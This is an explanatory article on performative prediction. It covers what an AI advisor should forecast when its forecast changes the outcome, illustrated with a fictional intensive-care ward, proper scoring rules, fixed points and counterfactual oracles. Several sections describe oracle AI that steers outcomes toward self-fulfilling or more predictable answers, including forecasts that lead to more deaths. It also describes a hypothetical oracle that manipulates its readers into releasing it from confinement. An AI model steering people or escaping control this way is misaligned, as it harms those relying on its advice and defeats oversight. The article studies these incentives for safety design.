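# What an AI advisor should predict when its advice changes the outcome

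## How does advice change the outcome it predicts?

An AI advisor gives a forecast or a recommendation to a person, who then decides what to do. A hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of death, and the clinicians choose a treatment. A school district's model estimates a student's chance of graduating, and the school decides who gets extra help. These decisions affect the outcome, so the forecast becomes one of the causes of the event it describes. Researchers call such a forecast a performative prediction.

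When people act on a prediction, they can make it fail or make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two models that hospitals use. One estimates a patient's chance of being readmitted soon after discharge. A high estimate prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the forecast is self-negating. The other estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can persuade the clinical team to stop life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts are often self-negating too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends a departing concert crowd down the fastest road until that road is jammed.

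It is then unclear what the advisor should predict. "This patient's risk of death" could mean the risk once the clinicians have read the forecast, the risk if they had never seen it, or a separate risk for each treatment they might choose. The advisor could also predict which treatment the clinicians will choose. Each of these is a possible target, meaning the quantity that developers ask or train the advisor to predict, or score it on predicting. These targets can have quite different values for the same patient.

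### From business forecasts to oracle AI

Economists encountered this problem first. In the 1920s, the Harvard Economic Service published monthly reports on the economy's current state and direction. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, studied the Service's methods during a stay at Harvard and concluded that economic forecasting was impossible. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), Morgenstern (1928) argued that any widely accepted forecast causes reactions that make it fail. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he thought this difficulty was fundamental to forecasts about society but absent from forecasts about natural events, which don't change in response to being predicted.

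Morgenstern expected a published forecast to defeat itself, but a story about the same Service shows the opposite worry, that a forecast might come true because people read it. Dominquez reports the story in *Forecasting the Depression*, having heard it from the economist James Tobin, who had heard it from W. L. Crum, a professor at Harvard. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the Service noticed that its charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw nothing in business conditions to explain this, and he feared that a pessimistic forecast from so influential a source could itself do damage.

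Two papers answered Morgenstern formally in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can. In their example, suppliers of a commodity base their expectations partly on a published price forecast P, and those expectations help set the market price p that follows, so p = R(P) for some function R. In the other paper, Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to election forecasts, where voters may rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. (Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.) Both papers showed that if R is continuous and bounded, there is a correct public forecast, a P for which R(P) = P.

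That was enough to refute the claim of impossibility, but it may be of limited use to a practising forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and so may never find the correct number even if one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, examined a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg himself claimed only that a correct prediction is possible "conceptually", and in most cases.

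Machine learning researchers took up the subject much later. The field's standard theory assumes that a model cannot affect the source of its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner date the change to 2020, when Perdomo and several co-authors formally defined performative prediction.

AI safety researchers encountered the same problem when studying oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that answers questions about the world and pursues no goals of its own. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, trace the proposal to work by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom from 2012 onwards. The idea appeals because a system that only reports its estimates should have no reason to reshape the world. But people act on what an oracle tells them, and if training rewards forecasts for coming true, a capable system could in principle score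 higher by choosing self-fulfilling answers. One proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which its trainers score only on episodes in which nobody reads its answer.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) links these proposals to the debate of 1928 and 1954. Heitzig argues that the danger is that several different answers would each come true if announced, which leaves the system to choose among them. He does not consider the influence itself a fault, because people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence them.

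### One patient and many possible outcomes

Four symbols describe a single use of an advisor. The features x are what the record shows about the case before anyone decides, such as a hospital patient's age, diagnosis and test results. The advisor turns x into advice r. A person reads r and makes a decision A. The outcome Y is then 1 if the event in question happens and 0 if it does not.

In an intensive care ward, suppose x describes one type of patient, r is a stated risk of death, A is the choice between continuing intensive care and withdrawing it, and Y = 1 if the patient dies. Such a patient dies with probability 0.3 if intensive care continues and 0.9 if it is withdrawn. Clinicians who receive no advice withdraw care in 20% of such cases.

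These numbers are fictitious, but forecasts do steer treatment in this direction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that clinicians sometimes reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome. In small cell lung cancer, prognostic scores exist specifically to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

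Finding out what the advice changed means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians do this with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomized experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to causal questions in general. Each case has one potential outcome for each way events could have gone. Y(r) is the outcome the patient would have if the clinicians read advice r. For the same patient on the same day, Y(0.9) is the outcome if they read a risk of 0.9, Y(0.3) is the outcome if they read 0.3, and Y(none) is the outcome if they read nothing.

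Clinicians observe only one of these outcomes for each patient. Suppose they read 0.9, withdraw care, and the patient dies. Then Y(0.9) = 1, and nobody will learn whether the patient would have lived without a forecast. More data cannot settle the individual case, but it can provide an average. If the ward withheld the forecast from some patients at random, the share of those patients who died would estimate the probability that Y(none) = 1.

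The decision also determines which outcomes anyone sees. Y_a is the outcome under decision a. If a ward withdraws intensive care from a patient, the record shows the outcome without intensive care but not the outcome with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses potential outcomes to test whether AI recommendations improve human decisions, and it treats this "selective labels problem" as a central obstacle.

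On the ward, the forecast can affect the patient only through what the clinicians do, so Y(r) equals Y_a, where a is the decision that advice r produces. This would not hold if the patient also read the forecast and responded to it. Perdomo gives the example of a heart disease forecast that influences the person's own behaviour as well as their treatment. A would then have to include everything that people do in response to the forecast.

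### Four targets

In the formulas below, P stands for probability among patients with the same features x.

The unadvised outcome has probability P(Y(none) = 1). Left to themselves, the clinicians continue care in 80% of cases and withdraw it in 20%, so the risk is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42.

(This sum assumes that the clinicians' choice is unrelated to anything else that affects the patient's risk. If they tended to withdraw care from patients who were sicker in ways that x does not record, one could not simply multiply these figures.) No treatment on the ward gives this patient a risk of 0.42. The number depends on how often the staff withdraw care as well as on medical facts, and another ward with identical patients that withdrew care half the time would have an unadvised risk of 0.6.

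An action-conditional forecast leaves those habits out. It gives P(Y_a = 1) for every decision a that the person could take, which here is 0.3 with intensive care and 0.9 without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of climate projections, which predict a future temperature for each air pollution scenario without predicting which scenario will occur.

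To predict the unadvised decision, the advisor estimates P(A(none) = a) for each possible decision a, where A(none) is what the clinicians would decide without advice. On the ward, they would withdraw care with probability 0.2 and continue it with probability 0.8. These probabilities do not measure the risk of death.

The observed outcome is awkward to forecast because it depends on the forecast itself. The response function f(p) = P(Y(p) = 1) gives the true probability of death once the clinicians have read forecast p. It is the R of 1954 with a probability in place of a price. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) and *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also include the features x and write p*(x, ŷ), where ŷ is the decision in the earlier paper and the prediction in the later one. A forecast of the observed outcome is correct when p = f(p), which makes it a fixed point of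 f. Heitzig also counts a refusal to answer as a possible report, so the unadvised risk is another value of the same function, f(none) = 0.42.

What f looks like depends on how people react. If w(p) is the share of cases in which the clinicians withdraw care after reading p, then

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6 × w(p),

which lies between 0.3 and 0.9 whatever they do. Suppose they withdraw care whenever the stated risk is above 0.5, and continue it otherwise. Of 100 such patients 42 die when there is no advice. If the advisor announces 0.9, the ward withdraws care from all 100, 90 of them die, and the forecast is exactly right. If it announces 0.3, all 100 stay in intensive care, 30 die, and that forecast is exactly right as well. (Other reactions could leave only one forecast that comes true, or none.) If it announces 0.42, which is the correct unadvised risk, 30 patients die and the forecast looks too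 high.

| Target | Formula | Answer for the ward patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed outcome | p such that p = f(p) | 0.9 if the advisor announces 0.9; 0.3 if it announces 0.3 |
| Unadvised outcome | P(Y(none) = 1) | 0.42 |
| Action-conditional forecast | P(Y_a = 1) for each decision a | 0.3 with intensive care, 0.9 without |
| Unadvised decision | P(A(none) = a) for each decision a | withdraw care with probability 0.2 |

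The person reading the forecast will usually not know the response function f. Oesterheld and colleagues assume in their model that the forecaster knows f and the person asking does not. This seems reasonable for a capable advisor, which might well work out from past cases that the ward acts on a threshold of 0.5, even if no clinician there has ever stated the rule.

### Scoring a forecast

Developers can train an advisor by scoring its forecasts against outcomes, and they want a scoring rule that gives honest forecasts the highest score. Glenn Brier published the best-known such rule in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. In the form that Boeken and colleagues use, the Brier score is −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, either 1 or 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores −1.

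Take an advisor whose own estimate of the probability is q. If it reports p, it will score −(1 − p)² with probability q and −p² with probability 1 − q. Multiplied out, the expected score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The second term does not contain p, so the report does not affect it. The first term is zero when p = q and negative otherwise, so the honest report scores best. With q = 0.42, the average score is −0.244 for reporting 0.42, −0.258 for reporting 0.3, and −0.474 for reporting 0.9.

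A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, a standard training objective for large language models.

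The derivation holds q fixed while p varies. This is reasonable for rain, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. Boeken and colleagues found this condition stated in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. On the ward, q is f(p), so it changes with the forecast, and the derivation fails at the step where it sets the second term aside.

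For the unadvised outcome, q stays at 0.42 whatever the advisor announces, so the argument still holds, but the data needed to score the forecast are missing. Once the clinicians have read a forecast of 0.42, the ward's records contain Y(0.42) rather than Y(none), and with a threshold of 0.5 they show 30 deaths in 100. Against those records, the correct unadvised risk of 0.42 scores −0.224 on average, while a report of 0.3 scores −0.21. An advisor that started with the correct answer would therefore learn to stop reporting it.

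## What happens when the advisor predicts the outcome that will be observed?

Scoring an advisor against the ward's records makes the observed outcome its target, even if the developers didn't intend this. An honest answer is then a fixed point, a forecast p that is still correct after people respond to it, so that p = f(p). There may be no such forecast, or more than one, and an advisor trained for a high score may not give one even if it exists.

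### Three rules for the same ward

The next example changes only how the clinicians use the forecast. The patients' risk of death is still 0.3 under intensive care and 0.9 without it.

In the earlier example, care is withdrawn whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, because treatment is judged futile above that point. This futility rule has two fixed points, 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.9 scores better. An honest forecast q has an expected Brier loss (the score without its minus sign, so lower is better) of q(1 − q), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at 0.9. An advisor that maximises its score will therefore announce 0.9, and 90 patients in 100 will die, although an equally honest forecast of 0.3 would have led to 30 deaths.

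The score contains no term for deaths. The loss is lower at 0.9 only because an outcome that happens nine times in ten is easier to predict than one that happens three times in ten. If intensive care cut the risk to 0.05, the honest forecast of 0.05 would have a loss of 0.0475, and the same advisor would announce that forecast, which keeps patients alive. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a preference for more predictable outcomes undesirable even in an advisor whose forecasts are otherwise accurate.

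Now suppose beds are short, and the clinicians give intensive care only to patients whose forecast exceeds 0.5. Under this rescue rule, the risk is 0.9 after any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.3 after any higher forecast, so no forecast can equal the risk it produces. In a public-health version from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections prompts policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections. If policymakers act on every forecast above 0.5 and their measures always work, a forecaster who must give a single number cannot be right.

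The advisor still has to report something, and under the rescue rule its best report is 0.5. The Brier loss is then 0.25 whether a patient lives or dies, and every other report has a higher expected loss. At 0.5 the clinicians give no intensive care, and 90 patients in 100 die. A report of 0.51 would have saved 60 of them, but its expected loss is 0.2541.

The clinicians could also respond by degrees and give intensive care with probability p. Under this proportional rule,

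f(p) = 0.3p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.6p,

and the only fixed point is p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. To find the report with the best score, put f(p) into the expected loss:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 2.2p² − 2.4p + 0.9.

The loss is smallest at p = 2.4/4.4, or about 0.545. Once the clinicians have read 0.545, the true risk is about 0.573. The advisor therefore does better with this forecast than with the honest one, which would match the true risk after the clinicians read it. The lower number leads to less care, which pushes the risk further from 0.5 and makes deaths slightly more predictable. The loss falls only from 0.2461 to 0.2455, but about one more patient in every hundred dies.

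The same calculation works for any smooth response function. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where the slope f′(p) is the change in true risk per unit change in the forecast. The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the report is exactly 0.5. (The futility rule produces honest reports because its response function is flat around both 0.3 and 0.9.) When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the slope is positive and the best report exaggerates, lying further from 0.5 than the truth. When they are self-negating, it lies closer to 0.5 than the truth.

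### When does an honest forecast exist?

The rescue rule has no honest forecast because its response function jumps. A continuous response function always has at least one, as economists proved in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting risk up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A continuous response function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that never leaves the square. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same guarantee.

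The response function of a ward with many clinicians may have no jump, even if each clinician follows a strict threshold. Suppose that under the rescue rule the clinicians' cut-offs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that range the response function is f(p) = 0.9 − 3(p − 0.4), so 0.525 is a correct forecast.

The function f has only one fixed point if its Lipschitz constant L is below 1, meaning that a change in the forecast changes the true risk by at most L times as much. With two fixed points, the risk would have to change by exactly as much as the forecast between them, which is impossible when L is below 1. A continuous self-negating response also has just one fixed point, however steep it is, because a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once. So when the response is continuous, only self-fulfilling forecasts can leave several honest answers.

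Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces that the probability of a run is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the true probability matches the announcement. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe scores the same as one that means it will probably fail. The AI would score best by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true probability to 0.946 and lowers the loss to 0.054.

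### How inaccurate is the best-scoring report?

Switching to another scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are response functions with exactly one honest forecast where some other report scores higher. Their proof starts from an extreme case in which every forecast comes true. A strictly proper rule gives some of those forecasts higher scores than others. If the forecast's influence on the outcome is then weakened very slightly, so that only one forecast p* is exactly right, the scores barely change. A forecast that clearly beat p* before still beats it, although it is now slightly inaccurate.

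A further theorem suggests that this case is normal rather than rare. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring report is almost surely not a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Between those extremes, the best-scoring report is honest only through the sort of coincidence that the slope formula describes.

They also bound the error. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p. The error is then at most

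L × (slope of G at p) / (curvature of G at p).

For the Brier score with two outcomes, the bound is L × |p − 0.5|, so the error is at most half of L. With the proportional rule, L is 0.6 and the bound is 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027, which equals the gap between 0.545 and 0.573 before rounding.

The bound is smaller for a rule whose G curves sharply compared with its slope. An exponential works because if the slope is e^(Kp), the curvature is K times as large, so the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere. For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use such rules to make the error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on L.

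However, these scoring rules penalize misreports very unevenly. With L = 0.6 and a permitted error of 0.01, a small misreport lowers the advisor's score over a thousand times more near 2/3 than near 1/2. A model trained this way might learn to predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Every scoring rule with the same guarantee provably has this defect, and the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. When there are several honest forecasts, these rules also still rank them. Because G is convex, the highest-scoring honest forecast is always either the lowest or the highest.

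Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. If the ward wanted separate probabilities for death, survival with disability and full recovery, and all anyone knew about the response was a limit on L, no proper scoring rule could reduce the error below a certain level. For small L, that level grows at least in proportion to L.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score to see how large the errors might be. They measured error as the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, which for a yes-or-no outcome is √2 times the difference in the probability of yes. Their two-outcome simulations used linear response functions with slopes between 0 and 1. The largest errors matched the theoretical bound for slopes up to 0.5 and shrank for steeper slopes.

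In an example near that worst case, the slope is 0.5 and the honest forecast is 0.51, so f(p) = 0.255 + 0.5p. The best-scoring report is 1, which makes the true probability 0.755. The advisor therefore reports certainty about an event that fails to happen about one time in four.

A simulation with five outcomes used 1,000 random linear response functions, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The average error was 0.100, with a median of 0.076, and a quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The best report was 0.152 from the fixed point on average. The strength of the forecast's influence correlated only modestly with the error (0.31), and the location of the fixed point mattered more. These are toy functions chosen for mathematical convenience, so the averages don't estimate the error for any real advisor, but they do make it hard to assume that the error will be negligible.

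### Scoring the gap, or auditing the forecaster

The second term of the expected loss, f(p)(1 − f(p)), causes the problem because it falls when the outcome becomes more predictable. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules cannot in general elicit correct forecasts when forecasts affect outcomes. They propose removing that term by scoring an unbiased estimate of the divergence between the forecast and the outcomes it produces.

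On the ward, one such estimate requires only two patients. Suppose the advisor gives the same forecast p for two patients with the same features, and their outcomes y₁ and y₂ are independent once the clinicians have read it. The score −(p − y₁)(p − y₂) then has expected value −(p − f(p))². This is zero at every fixed point and negative everywhere else, so the best report under the proportional rule becomes 0.5625. Under the futility rule, 0.3 and 0.9 tie. The advisor no longer gains by choosing the forecast that leads to more deaths, but it has no reason to avoid that forecast either.

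Another approach is to penalise misreporting directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who faces audits. The expert reports p̂ for an event that would have probability p if the forecast had no influence. Chan considers two ways the forecast can change that probability. With drift, the probability moves towards the forecast and becomes αp̂ + (1 − α)p, where α measures the influence. With reversion, an extreme forecast pushes the probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win stay at home.

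By Chan's standard, an honest expert reports p, which is closer to the unadvised outcome than to the observed one. With drift, p also matches the observed outcome's probability, because reporting p leaves the probability at p. Under reversion, however, the report usually moves the probability away from p. If p is 0.8 and the expert reports 0.8, the probability falls to 0.692, so the honest report will look wrong when compared with the recorded outcomes.

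An audit imposes an expected fine that grows with the distance between p̂ and p. Chan proves that however large the fine, no strictly proper scoring rule makes p the best report, except when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. A small misreport brings a gain in proportion to its size, but the fine is almost flat near the honest report, so a small enough lie always pays. For the Brier score with drift and an expected fine of (k/2)(p̂ − p)², the best report is

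p̂ = p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

as long as the denominator is positive and the result stays between 0 and 1. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the expert reports 0.80 when there is no audit, 0.75 when k = 1 and 0.71 when k = 9.

In Chan's model, the advisor reports honestly if a fixed payment replaces the scoring rule, so that only the audit fine depends on the report. The advisor then has no incentive to misreport, because the honest report minimises the fine. This might suit a human expert whose documents an investigator could subpoena. Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, and that the model assumes an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the true p. In practice, a false forecast may look just as plausible as the true one.

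### Stability and optimality

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, named the two relevant standards in a 2020 paper. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss when each model is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have better fitted the outcomes that the first model's forecasts produced. Under the proportional rule, 0.545 is optimal and 0.5625 is stable. Under the futility rule, 0.3 and 0.9 are both stable, but only 0.9 is optimal. If the scoring rule is strictly proper and the advisor can report any probability, the stable forecasts are exactly the honest ones.

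In their later survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low loss, learning and steering. Learning means fitting the outcomes that already occur, and steering means shifting the outcomes to ones that are easier to fit. Under the futility rule, an advisor that has been announcing 0.3 has a loss of 0.21. Judged on the existing records, a forecast of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.57. But if the advisor announces 0.9, the clinicians withdraw care and the loss falls to 0.09, an improvement that comes entirely from steering.

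An optimiser that treats the outcomes as fixed cannot gain this way. The standard example is repeated retraining, in which developers deploy a model, fit a new one to the resulting outcomes, deploy that, and repeat. On the ward, each round replaces the forecast p with f(p). Under the proportional rule, a forecast that starts at the unadvised risk of 0.42 moves to 0.648, then 0.511, then 0.593, and is within 0.001 of 0.5625 after ten rounds.

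The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift per unit change in the model. γ measures how strongly the loss curves as the model changes, and β measures how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. For squared error on the ward, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition is that the slope stays below 1 in size. The theorem also shows that each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.6 with the proportional rule.

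If the condition fails, retraining may or may not settle. The futility rule violates the condition because its response function jumps, but retraining still settles immediately, at 0.3 if the first forecast is 0.5 or lower and at 0.9 if it is higher. The number of patients who die therefore depends on an arbitrary first forecast. Under the rescue rule, the forecast alternates between 0.9 and 0.3 for ever. It still alternates if the clinicians' cut-offs are spread between 0.4 and 0.6, although 0.525 would then be a correct forecast.

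Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on records from earlier deployments as well as the latest one reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems. They also observed faster convergence on several benchmarks. If each round on the ward with spread cut-offs fits the average of all earlier rounds, the forecasts start at 0.42 and go to 0.84, 0.57, 0.51 and then 0.525, where they stay.

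Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that developers can confirm a model is stable from its own records alone, by testing whether any other model would fit them better, whereas confirming that it is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under every other model. The survey reports that the theory now extends well beyond the 2020 assumptions, to losses that are not convex, where retraining may only come close to a stable point, and to populations that adapt gradually over several deployments. But Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Most experiments add an artificial response to a fixed dataset, so there is little evidence on whether real responses are weak enough for the convergence theorems to apply.

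The records can't show that a stable forecast is a bad one, because the outcomes match it either way. If the futility ward has settled on 0.9, the advisor predicts that 90 in 100 patients will die, and 90 in 100 do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Oesterheld and colleagues still think retraining could be safer than directly optimising the score, because the starting point and other accidents determine which honest forecast the system reaches, and the system does not choose it to achieve a goal. They obtain similar results for prediction markets, where equilibrium forecasts are close to fixed points when each trader has little influence on the price.

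### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig proposed in June 2026 that the oracle, instead of choosing among honest forecasts, should report a set of probabilities fully determined by a rule. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each become the true probability if announced.

The obvious condition is that the probability that results from announcing a set should lie inside the set. This is too weak, because {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it and the oracle would have to choose between them. So Heitzig asks for more. A reader might narrow the set down and act on only part of it, and the answer should hold up in that case too. Let f(C) be the probability that results when readers act on the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability when the oracle gives no answer. The oracle should report the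 smallest set C for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set C contains every probability that some reading of C would bring about, and no others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that exactly one smallest such set exists, even when no single number is correct. This smallest set always includes the probability of the outcome when the advisor gives no answer. If the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary point forecast.

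The smallest set can leave out some honest forecasts. In the startup example, the process that builds the set starts at the no-answer probability of 0.4, drifts down towards 0.1 and never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. The result is roughly the interval from 0.10 to 0.26 plus a few scattered points up to 0.40. Heitzig therefore defines an even-handed version, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the no-answer probability and every single-number forecast that would come true. For the startup, this is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. A founder who reads it learns very little, and in Heitzig's model, announcing it leaves her chance of success at about 0.41, almost the same as without an answer.

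The ward example has the same drawback when the advisor must answer with an interval. This assumes that clinicians who read a range respond somewhere between how they would respond to the single values in it. The risk without advice is 0.42 throughout.

| Clinicians' rule | Honest single forecasts | Smallest interval | Even-handed interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Futility: withdraw care above 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
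| Rescue: give care only above 0.5 | none | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| Proportional: give care with probability p | 0.5625 | 0.42 to 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.65 |

The range from 0.30 to 0.90 covers every risk that a mixture of treatments could produce, so the clinicians learn from it only the risks with and without intensive care. Under the proportional rule, one correct number exists, but the interval is still wide because it has to include the unadvised risk.

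The smallest interval is more informative under the futility rule, but it depends on the ward's habits. If a ward withdrew care from half of these patients when it had no advice, its unadvised risk would be 0.60 and its smallest interval would run from 0.60 to 0.90. Given that interval, clinicians who follow the futility rule would withdraw care from everyone, and 90 patients in 100 would die even though the oracle had exercised no discretion.

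Heitzig leaves open whether the smallest or the even-handed set is the better standard, and offers both as possible tie-breaking rules for Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals. Either standard requires estimates of f(C) for reports the oracle has never made. Heitzig lists this as another open question, because outcomes are observed only for the report the oracle actually made.

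## How can an advisor predict what would have happened without its advice?

The ward's records contain no examples of what happens without advice, because the clinicians have read a forecast for every patient. Developers who want the advisor to predict this therefore have to create some examples, which they can do by withholding a few forecasts from everyone and seeing what happens to those patients.

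Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a training scheme on this idea to prevent manipulation. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gives whichever answer earns the most reward, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade its readers to release it from confinement, which earns the maximum reward. If people read every answer, the oracle gives that one. If its operators always switch it off before anyone reads its answer, it gains nothing from either manipulation or accuracy. In their solution, the counterfactual oracle, people read most of the answers, but the oracle is rewarded only for the unread ones.

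### One forecast, step by step

On the ward, the scheme would work like this:

1. The clinicians ask for a patient's risk of death, and the advisor produces a forecast p. Nobody sees it yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the forecast. The probability of erasure, ε, is small, say 1%.
3. If the draw erases the forecast, no person ever sees it. The clinicians treat the patient without it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, looks it up in a source that the developers chose beforehand, and scores the forecast.
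4. If the draw spares the forecast, the advisor gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do the clinicians read p.

The advisor has to answer before the draw. If it knew that the clinicians would read a particular forecast, every possible answer would score 0, and the scoring would give it no reason to prefer a true one. Because it doesn't know, it has to prepare every answer for the case in which nobody reads it, even though the clinicians usually do read it.

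*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the draw as a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". The system can influence the world only in read mode and is rewarded only in reward mode, so it gains nothing from its influence.

The episode also has to end when the reward arrives. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle aims only at its score on the current question. An oracle that also aimed at its scores on later questions might still gain from an answer that people read, if that answer made those questions easier.

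### Why the best answer is the unadvised risk

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I × S(Y, p),

where I is 1 if the draw erases the forecast and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the advisor's expected reward for reporting p is

ε × [−(p − f(none))² − f(none)(1 − f(none))] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The bracketed term is the ordinary expected Brier score with f(none) in place of q. In an erased case nobody has read p, so the patient's risk is f(none) whatever p was, and the honest report p = f(none) scores best. The factor ε scales the reward but doesn't change which p maximizes it.

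The formula doesn't include f(p), the response to a forecast that people read. So f(p) can jump, rise or fall without changing the best answer, which is 0.42 under the futility, rescue and proportional rules. The same argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule, and for quantities such as a share price, where the best answer is the expected value given that nobody reads the forecast.

The proof needs a draw that has nothing to do with the patient, since otherwise the erased patients would not be typical. It also needs a draw that the advisor cannot influence. The Brier score is never above 0, so an erased forecast of 0.42 costs the advisor 0.244 on average and a forecast that the clinicians read costs it nothing. An advisor that could affect the draw would have an incentive to avoid erasure. (Adding 1 to every score would give it the opposite incentive without changing the best forecast.)

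Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If the public saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased predictions.

The oracle's error fell to zero on its unpublished predictions, but not on its published ones. If a company would have made 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, the public reacts, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true. Across all 26 companies, a perfectly trained oracle's published predictions have a mean squared error of about 19. The scheme is working as intended, because the oracle is trained to predict the profit each company would have made if nobody had seen the prediction.

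Armstrong later showed that the design does not need a reward, after Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a plain sequence predictor would work. Such a predictor forecasts the next observation o from a history h of past observations and predictions. Each time the draw erases a prediction, the developers add a special marker e to the history. They always ask for the best forecast of o given h followed by e, even when people will read the answer. This is sound if the erased prediction p cannot leak out, so that P(o | h, e, p) is the same for every p.

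Developers can also run the same predictor without the marker. The difference between the two forecasts roughly measures how much the advice is likely to change the outcome.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in machine learning terms. An erased case is one that the developers have selected as a training example. The advisor's forecast is the model's output, the recorded outcome is the label, and training reduces the distance between them. Nothing the model produces can affect the label, and the model keeps learning for as long as people use it.

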